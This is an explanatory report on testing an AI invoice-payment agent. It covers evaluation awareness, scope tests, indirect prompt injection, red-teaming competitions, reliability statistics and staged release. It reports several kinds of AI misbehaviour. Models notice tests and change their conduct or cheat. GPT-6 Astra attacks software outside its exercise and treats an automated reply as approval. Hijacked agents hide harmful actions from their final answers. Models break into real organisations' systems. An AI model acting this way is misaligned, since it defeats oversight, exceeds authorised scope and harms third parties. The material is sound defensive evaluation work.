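| Model | Test | Share of runs showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed Codex tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed Codex tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audit | 36% |
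| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | 43% |
| Six OpenAI models | Test of whether they respect warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI and Apollo counted cases where the model said it was being tested. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and counted a run when a judge linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made. Still, the rate rises from older to newer models wherever the same test covers both. OpenAI also saw more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a similar trend in Chinese models, which went from almost no test awareness to near the American level within months.

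Counts based on models' written reasoning probably underestimate how often models consider who they are talking to. The research group Transluce found that models answer somewhat more cautiously when they believe they are talking to an employee of an AI company. Its head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned this belief in their reasoning but newer ones no longer do.

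Knowing that it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempted models to cheat. The sentence told them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

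In OpenAI's November study, the models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How they interpreted the test's purpose made a large difference. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The comparison with real use is approximate because OpenAI could only roughly match the tests with real cases.

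So a company can't just assume its agent will behave worse outside the test and add a safety margin. Testers mostly respond in one of three ways.

OpenAI makes its tests more like real work by starting its replays from real tasks. When a model tried to tell the replay from the original, it picked the replay as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%. Small inconsistencies in a simulated tool's answers can be enough to reveal a test.

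Evaluators also exclude runs in which the model mentions a test. When OpenAI excluded them, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all runs. This supports the comparison between the two models, but the filter misses runs in which a model recognises the test without mentioning it.

Researchers can also change the model's belief on purpose and measure the difference, as peralice did. This addresses cheema's complaint that Anthropic's 43% figure measures how often awareness affected a choice, but not whether the choice got better or worse.

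The invoice company has an easier job than these testers because it has real invoices. It can run the agent in *shadow mode*, where the agent processes each invoice as it arrives but a clerk makes the actual payment. The company then has to simulate only the bank's replies. It can also give the agent the same few hundred invoices with and without a note saying that this is a test. If the agent is much more careful with the note, the other test results need to be re-examined.

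### Tasks that differ from the real work

In September 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, added that each step from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation. Two tests of GPT-6 Astra from the same month illustrate the difficulty.

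The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put models in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with a vulnerable service nearby that they were not supposed to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

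Both tests measure whether an agent stays within its authorised scope when it is stuck on a hacking task, but they rank the two models in opposite order, so anyone who had seen only one test would have predicted the other's ranking wrongly. OpenAI warns in its card that the zero it reports is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI ran its test with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, and says the model may have acted as it did because it noticed the simulation.

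The wording of the instructions also mattered. In an early count in OpenAI's card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Even if the runs were independent, 2 failures in 500 would give an upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. If a company's agent may ask a clerk for help, the company has to decide how the clerk will answer in the test, because a stock reply can change what the agent does next.

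Mistakes in building the test can have similar effects. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no security staff to respond and no cloud services, which most real companies use.

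For the invoice agent, the most likely problem is that the test invoices have a different mix of document types from the real ones. Suppose the agent makes mistakes on 0.02% of clean electronic invoices and 0.3% of scanned ones. If 90% of the test invoices are clean, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.3% = 0.048%, well within the owner's limit. If only 60% of the real invoices are clean, the rate in use is 0.6 × 0.02% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 0.132%, which exceeds the limit. More tests with the same mix would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The company should record the error rate for each kind of invoice so that it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

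### What a good result supports

Suppose the agent handles 2,995 independent payments on randomly drawn recent invoices, a reliable grader finds none of them wrong, and the agent behaves the same whether or not there are signs that it is being tested. The company can then claim, at 95% confidence, that this version with these settings makes fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000 on invoices of that kind.

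The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a result this good would occur at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent meets the target, which would also depend on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

If 1 in 1,000 payments is wrong, the errors cost about £50 a day on £50,000 of daily payments, provided that the wrong payments are of average size. The test doesn't guarantee that they are, and one wrong payment of £10,000 would cost as much as 200 days at that rate. The kernel's proof rules out a payment of £50,000, and the evaluation makes a full day of wrong payments implausible in normal use.

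A low average error rate can also hide a group of invoices that the agent always gets wrong. If a small supplier sends 1 invoice in 5,000 and the agent misreads every one, the overall error rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points, and the test will probably include none of that supplier's invoices. The supplier will notice the errors before they are visible in the overall rate, which is one reason to collect outcome data after release.

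The claim doesn't cover a forger who studies the agent. The test treats invoices as random draws from normal business, but a forger can send one version after another until the agent pays and then reuse whatever worked.

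## Adversarial testing: what attempts to break the system can establish

A forger needs only one kind of invoice that the agent handles wrongly. If normal business produces that kind once in a million invoices, the weakness barely changes the average failure rate, but the forger can send it every time.

In *adversarial testing*, or red-teaming, people or programs look for weaknesses by trying to make the system fail. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes a program that attacks AI agents, treats robustness as a worst-case property. A test that omits one kind of attack can therefore overstate robustness, however thoroughly it covers the others.

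### Instructions inside an invoice

Suppose a forger emails a £4,000 invoice in the name of a listed supplier. He can try to make it look genuine, as forgers did before there were agents. He can also add a line that a clerk would not notice, telling the agent to skip the purchase-order check and pay at once.

The added line is an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads while working. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent as its user. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also calls the indirect kind *agent hijacking*. CAISI is the part of NIST that tests AI models.

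A hijacked agent may also hide what it did. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition to hijack agents. Most attacks counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The invoice company therefore can't rely on the agent's daily summary to reveal a hijacking.

Even if the model does whatever the forger wants, the kernel's three limits still hold if the proof's assumptions do. If the list holds account numbers, a forger whose account isn't on it gets nothing. To profit, he has to be a dishonest supplier, get into a supplier's account, or trick a clerk into changing an account number on the list.

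*How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar arrangement for Google's agent. Classifiers scan incoming pages and emails for prompt injections, but no detector catches them all, so fixed rules outside the model also limit which web addresses the agent can contact.

The kernel does not protect against an agent failing to make a payment. A hidden instruction could tell the agent to leave a competitor's invoice unpaid. Similarly, in one scenario in the competition, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

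### Planning the attack

A test result means little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker the testers played. The company should write down a description of that attacker before testing starts.

| Item | Plan for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the simulated bank to receive an order for money the company does not owe |
| Knowledge | The kernel's three rules, the approved list, the agent's prompt and some genuine invoices |
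| Access | The mailbox where invoices arrive, with a view of every tool call the agent makes |
| Budget | Four testers for ten working days, with an attack program to help them |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 300 attempts, whatever has happened by then |

These testers know more about the system than most attackers would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows the security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the design is known. The paper distinguishes three levels of access to the model: its internal numbers, the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or only the outputs. A company using a hosted model can usually give its testers only the outputs.

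Testers must be able to see why an attempt failed and adjust the next one accordingly. Replaying published attacks shows only whether the agent resists those attacks, and its developers may have trained it on them.

The main test uses the full system, with the kernel and every other safeguard on. The company then repeats it with one safeguard off at a time, always against the simulated bank, to learn what each contributes. Suppose the company also has a filter that scans invoices for hidden instructions. The results of 300 attempts in each set-up might look like this:

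| Set-up | Wrong payments the agent ordered | Wrong payments the bank received |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 4 | 0 |
| Filter off | 21 | 3 |
| Kernel off | 5 | 5 |

With everything on, all four orders named unlisted payees, and the kernel refused them. The proof had already established that the kernel would refuse such orders, so these attempts provide no evidence about the remaining risk. If 200 of the 300 attempts aimed at unlisted payees, only the other 100 can help assess that risk. The company should tell its testers to target payments that the kernel allows.

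The testers also need time to adapt to each set-up. Otherwise the second row shows only how the filter affects attacks designed to get past it.

Attack success rates can vary widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment and found no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

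A safeguard can also stop attacks by preventing the agent from doing its work. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which a detection tool called PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged. The tool stopped most attacks, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. The number of genuine invoices left unpaid in each set-up therefore matters here too.

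### Counting attempts and deciding when to stop

Testers should record every attempt, including the clumsy ones, because the success rate depends on which attempts they count. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

The testers should also repeat their attempts, since the same text can work once and fail the next time. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, some failed. The rerun success rate was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT families. Likewise, an attack that failed once might succeed on another try.

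A stopping rule matters most when the company repairs the system between attacks. Suppose the true success rate is 1% per attempt, and after each success the developers make a change that does no good. The testers then start counting again from zero and stop when they reach 300 failures in a row. The average number of attempts this takes is

(1/0.99³⁰⁰ − 1) / 0.01 ≈ 1,940.

A company that keeps repeating the test will eventually get a clean run of 300 attempts by luck alone. It should decide in advance how many rounds it will run and publish the results of every round.

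AISI's tool optstop continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. That makes sense for measuring an average, but in adversarial testing a stable success rate may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas. In the competition, successes against three of the models began to rise faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because a participant had found a better strategy and others reused it.

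### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose all 300 attempts target payments the kernel would allow, and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1%.

That sounds low, but a forger can try again. At a rate equal to the bound, the chance of at least one success in *m* tries after *n* clean tests is

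1 − 0.05^(*m*/*n*).

For *m* = 100 and *n* = 300, this is about 63%. To lower it to 5%, the company would need 5,841 attempts without a success.

The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to failed attempts. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that clerks notice a failed attempt with probability *d* and then block the forger permanently. Even if he is willing to keep trying indefinitely, his chance of succeeding before he is blocked is *p* / [*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)], or about 5% when *p* = 1% and *d* = 20%. The company can therefore reduce its risk a lot by having the agent report suspicious invoices as well as reject them, although a forger who can return under another name can start again.

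Real attempts are not independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks on that model succeeded in a test by Gray Swan.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because attacks succeed quickly on some tasks and nearly always fail on others. That helps a company whose agent does one of the resistant tasks, but the company can't tell from the average which kind its agent does, so it has to test its own.

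### When attackers are better than the testers

The 1% bound applies only to attempts like those the testers made. Nasr and colleagues showed that such a figure can be badly misleading. They examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which the user personally persuades a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates.

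Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power to attack each defence with methods that kept revising the attack in response to the results. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them add wording to the prompt meant to keep the model on the user's task. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95%. The team also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of the two defences and 178 on the other.

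If 3 of 300 fixed attacks had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would have been about 2.6%. That bound would have been correct for the fixed attacks, but useless for predicting how often the adaptive attacks would succeed.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, and they warn that their attack success rates are not comparable between defences. Their study shows that near-zero success rates for weak attackers are poor evidence that a defence is secure. It doesn't show how often a system with several safeguards would fail.

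A large number of successful attacks can also be misleading. Help Net Security describes an experiment from *PIPETTE* (2026) in which researchers used two automated attack tools on the same small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. When the researchers tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the version trained on the larger set failed on up to 19 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller set failed on up to 11.

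The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the more prolific tool was reusing a few tricks with different wording. A supplier who claims that its agent has faced thousands of attacks should say how many distinct techniques those attacks used.

Automated attacks are also improving. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered skilled people the best source of attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. In scenarios from a 2025 injection competition, this model succeeded much more often than human attackers. According to a footnote, the result does not mean that the model is generally better than people at attacking. Still, a company that tested its system only by hand may have used weaker attacks than those it will face.

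### What competitions and laboratories have measured

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition, held in March and April 2025, that offered $171,800 in prizes for getting AI agents to break their rules. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

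Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a wrong payment, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours. After ten attempts, most models failed on nearly all of them.

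Dziemian and colleagues report a competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Even the most resistant model failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. More skilled attackers could still exceed those rates, which average over everyone who took part. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. An attacker who starts with that family will do much better than the average participant.

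Attacks also carried over from one model to another, mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A forger can therefore develop an attack on a strong model at home and send the invoice company only the finished version, so the company's clerks would never see his failed attempts.

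Newer models do better in adversarial tests, though the differences between models are large. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published for its own models and its competitors'. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives later figures from Gray Swan.

| Model | Source of the figure | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
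|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

Anthropic's and Gray Swan's figures may come from different sets of attacks, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between them isn't meaningful. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train on them, and it continues to collect attacks from the public. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for a new round aimed at agents.

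Developers' own reports are harder to compare. When VentureBeat compared four companies' documents in mid-2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI had published tests for one, using known attacks, and Google had published none.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. Even if those scenarios were an independent random sample of the attacks the model will face, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%. The article also cites OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

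### Failure budgets

After measuring a failure rate, a company has to decide whether it is low enough. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, proposes setting limits on failure rates and approving a rule for a group of agents only if the rates in trials stay within those limits.

Chen's method changes one rule and keeps the agents, their goals and the task the same, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the rule. Chen demonstrates this with a game in which three AI agents must together contribute enough resources to reach a target. If they fall short, the rule determines which of them to eliminate. Chen ran 33,924 games with five rules and seven models. For every model, changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points.

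No rule was safest for all the models. Eliminating the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro and worst for four others. Small changes to a rule's wording also mattered. When GPT-5.1 was told that the poorest agent would be eliminated, a poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of single-round games, compared with 22% when it wasn't told who would bear the loss.

An operator using Chen's procedure runs trials with its own model and conditions. It rejects a rule if the agents too often fail collectively or sacrifice a weaker member, or if their behaviour drifts too far over repeated use. Any change to the model, the prompt or the rule requires new trials. Chen leaves the numbers to the operator.

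The procedure compares the estimated failure rate with the allowed rate, which is risky when there are few trials. A rule with a true failure rate of 3% has a 40% chance of showing no failures in 30 trials, so the company should compare the upper bound on the estimate with the allowed rate instead. Chen's game also has no outside attacker. To use the method against forgers, the company would have to include adaptive testers in the trials and keep their skill and budget the same for each rule.

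The invoice agent's failure budget can be based on how much money its owner is willing to lose. Suppose the owner will accept an average loss of £1,000 from a forger who makes 100 attempts, and that a successful forger takes a full day's £100,000 before anyone notices. The forger's chance of success over the 100 attempts must then be at most 1%, or about 0.01% per attempt. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

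A stricter kernel would allow a much smaller test. Suppose the company adds a rule that no supplier may receive more than £10,000 a day, proves that the kernel enforces it, and assumes that the forger can profit from only one supplier's account. The company can now accept a chance of forgery succeeding as high as 10%, and about 2,840 attempts without a success would be enough.

### What an unsuccessful attack is worth

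Dijkstra's objection that testing never shows the absence of bugs applies especially to adversarial testing. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had all passed earlier tests.

Defenders of red-teaming reply that failed attempts to break a system are evidence of how secure it is, because some systems are measurably harder to break than others. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active participants. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence.

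How much a failed attack should reassure the company depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one. Call that probability *s*, and let *q* be the probability the company gave to a serious weakness before the test. If the testers find nothing, the probability falls to

*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*).

If *q* starts at 50%, testers with *s* = 80% lower it to about 17%, while testers with *s* = 20% lower it only to 44%.

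The company can estimate *s* by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the testers find. But it can plant only weaknesses that somebody has thought of, so the estimate will probably be too high. Testers' success against an easier target is even less informative. For example, the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL all failed against Opus 4.5.

Another way to grade the evidence is by how much a successful attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no broadly effective method that cost less than an estimated $14,000. The weakest model cost less than a hundredth as much to jailbreak as the strongest. These figures are for jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological and cyber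 attacks, so they don't apply to invoices, but a company can estimate the cost of attacking its own system in the same way.

In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours devising attacks for banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one of the models in the study. The cost was roughly $52 per successful strategy.

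Because of this objection, the company cannot claim that nobody can trick the invoice agent into paying a listed supplier. It can still claim that attackers with stated knowledge, skill and money failed, and that similar attackers would probably fail too. How useful this claim is depends on how much a forger could gain. If he could take £100,000 in a day, a test that cost £2,000 gives little evidence about what he would be willing to try.

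## Outcome data from real use: staged release, monitoring and incidents

The tests described so far used a simulated bank. Once the agent pays real suppliers, the company can collect outcome data. This data can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but only after the agent has made real mistakes. The company should therefore release the agent in stages that limit what a mistake can cost.

### Releasing the agent in stages

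The company should set the conditions for each stage before the stage begins. Otherwise, somebody who wants the savings can always find a reason why last week's error doesn't count. A plan for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Start when | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent processes all 200 invoices a day, and clerks make the real payments | The agent has passed its behavioural test, and retests confirm the repair of every High finding | The agent has made 4,742 orders with at most 1 wrong | The agent makes a second wrong order |
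| Small live share | The agent handles 20 invoices a day, a clerk approves each order, and the daily limit is £10,000 | Staff have practised switching the agent off and paying by hand | For 30 days, the bank statement has matched the kernel's record | The bank makes a payment that the kernel did not release |
| Wider use | The agent handles half the invoices, then all of them, and clerks check a random tenth of its payments | The clerks have time for the checks | After 30 days at half, the agent takes the rest | Clerks find 3 wrong payments among the 600 they check in 30 days, or any payment breaks a limit |

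Shadow running takes about 24 days. The figure of 4,742 comes from the test planned from the start to allow one failure.

The small live share tests what shadow running had to simulate, such as whether the bank's software ever sends an order twice. It cannot show that the agent makes few errors, because at 20 payments a day it would take 150 days to reach 3,000 payments. If a clerk stops a wrong order at this stage, the company should still count it as an agent error, since clerks won't approve every order later.

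In wider use, the trigger of 3 wrong payments is a compromise between false alarms and missed deterioration. With 600 payments checked a month, an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach the trigger by chance in about 2% of months. At 2 in 1,000 it would do so in 12% of months, and at 5 in 1,000 in 58%. Checking a tenth of the payments will therefore usually catch a large deterioration within a month or two, but can miss a small one for much longer.

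### What to record

A count of errors means little without the *exposure*, the number of times an error could have happened. Twelve corrections are alarming if clerks checked 300 orders, but much less so if they checked 6,000.

| Record | Example | Exposure to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Every order, with its payee, amount, invoice hash and software versions | Invoices received |
| Refusals by the kernel | An order to an unlisted payee | Orders made |
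| Corrections | A clerk changes an amount before payment | Orders that clerks checked |
| Complaints | A supplier reports a missing payment | Invoices due |
| Near misses | The agent pays a bill twice, and the supplier returns the money | Payments made |
| Losses | £4,000 paid on a forged invoice and never recovered | Money paid |

A correct refusal by the kernel does the company no harm, but a sudden rise in refusals may be the first sign of a forger or a changed model.

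The company should track exposure separately for each kind of invoice. Suppose only two forged invoices arrive in the first fifteen days and the agent rejects both. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate for forged invoices is then 1 − √0.05, or about 78%, however many genuine invoices it has handled correctly.

### How much a clean record supports

If 3,000 payments go out over fifteen days and nobody finds a wrong one, the same calculation as for a behavioural test gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of wrong payments. That assumes somebody would have noticed every wrong payment. If people notice only half of them, the 3,000 payments count as 1,500 and the bound rises to 0.2%.

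To show from use alone that an event occurs in fewer than 1 in 10 million payments, the company would need about 30 million payments without the event. At 200 payments a day, this would take about 410 years.

One company may not care about an event that rare. But if 10,000 companies use the same agent at the same rate, they make 2 million payments a day, and a 1-in-10-million event happens about every five days. Aircraft designers face the same problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

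They also worked out what an observer can expect after a clean record. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of none during a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). An observer with no idea of λ might begin by treating every rate as equally likely. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over that density gives the probability of no failure during a further time *t*:

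*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After fifteen clean days, the chance that the next fifteen will also be clean is 50%. The chance that the next year will be clean is 15/380, or about 4%.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test software that may fail in only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this, because the frequent ones appear first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. For one experimental program, the paper estimated that the last bug that had to be fixed would take 340,000 years to appear.

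Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.32 years of testing, and one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. The invoice kernel is such a system. At 1,000 requests a second, it could handle 30 million test requests in about eight hours.

The agent is harder to test this way, because somebody also has to know the right answer for each of 30 million invoices. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test software and the program that judges the answers can be trusted.

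Pooling records also saves time. Together, a thousand companies using the same agent would make 30 million payments in 150 days. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. A good pooled record could therefore hide a higher error rate at a company whose suppliers send unusual invoices.

Real payments can also fail together, such as when one supplier changes its layout. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

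After a wrong payment and a repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start the count again. Salako and Muhammad (2025) recommend this rule in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In one of their examples, an assessor who begins by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 clean operations to be about 99% confident that the next 46 will also be clean. With one failure, the assessor needs 9,229 operations in total. Even this rule can be too optimistic, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so the company also needs a long clean record after the repair.

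### Joining a proof to a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini's observer started from ignorance, but a company with a proof knows something before the first payment. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such knowledge with a clean record. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. Of all the complete sets of starting beliefs consistent with these, the method uses the one that gives the result least favourable to the system.

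In the simplest case, the assessor states a single number *p*, the probability that a given failure can never happen. For the invoice agent, the failure could be a payment that breaks one of the kernel's three limits. The proof makes a high *p* reasonable, but the assessor must allow for the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false, for example because someone forgot a route around the kernel.

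If the failure can happen, let its probability per payment be *x*. After *k* clean payments, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)^(*k*+*m*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)^*k*].

The method uses the value of *x* that makes this smallest. A large *x* would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny *x* would do little harm in the next *m* payments, so the worst value lies in between.

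When *m* = *k*, the answer is simple. Write *z* for (1 − *x*)^*k*, and the expression becomes

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*z*²] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*z*].

This is smallest when *z* = √*p*/(1 + √*p*), where it equals 2√*p*/(1 + √*p*).

The table gives the results after 3,000 clean payments, with Littlewood and Strigini's observer for comparison.

| Belief before the first payment | Next 15 days clean | Next year clean |
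|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, with all failure rates equally likely | 50% | 4% |
| 50% that the failure can never happen | At least 83% | At least 55% |
| 90% that the failure can never happen | At least 97% | At least 91% |

Before the first payment, the guaranteed minimum would have been 50% in the second row and 90% in the third. The proof therefore provides nearly all the confidence for the coming year, and the fifteen days add very little.

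The choice of *p* needs justification for the same reason. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses, an observer who starts from ignorance should expect the next use to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). If a supplier's last eight verified kernels never broke a proved rule in use, the probability for the next one is 9/10. The formula assumes the new kernel and its surroundings are similar to the old ones. Better statistics would help, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

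A single breach of a limit shows that the failure can happen, so *p* falls to zero. In this simplest version, so does the guaranteed probability of no future failures. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can avoid a zero guarantee by also stating how likely the failure rate is to lie within certain ranges, but the assessor needs evidence for those statements. If one payment over £10,000 gets through the kernel, the invoice company should stop the agent until somebody finds out which assumption was false.

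This is why proof suits rare, severe events and outcome data suits common ones. It would take 410 years to learn from outcome data whether the kernel stays within its limits, but a proof can give good reason to believe that it always will. For wrong payments, *p* is close to zero because nobody can reasonably believe that the agent will never misread an invoice. Wrong payments are also common enough that a few thousand payments give a useful estimate of their rate.

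Proof cannot rule out some rare but severe events, such as a £10,000 forgery from a listed supplier's account. The company can reduce the potential loss with a tighter limit, or decide openly to accept the risk.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

Most published outcome data on harm by agents come from investigations of incidents. For example, OpenAI and METR each published reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

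The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

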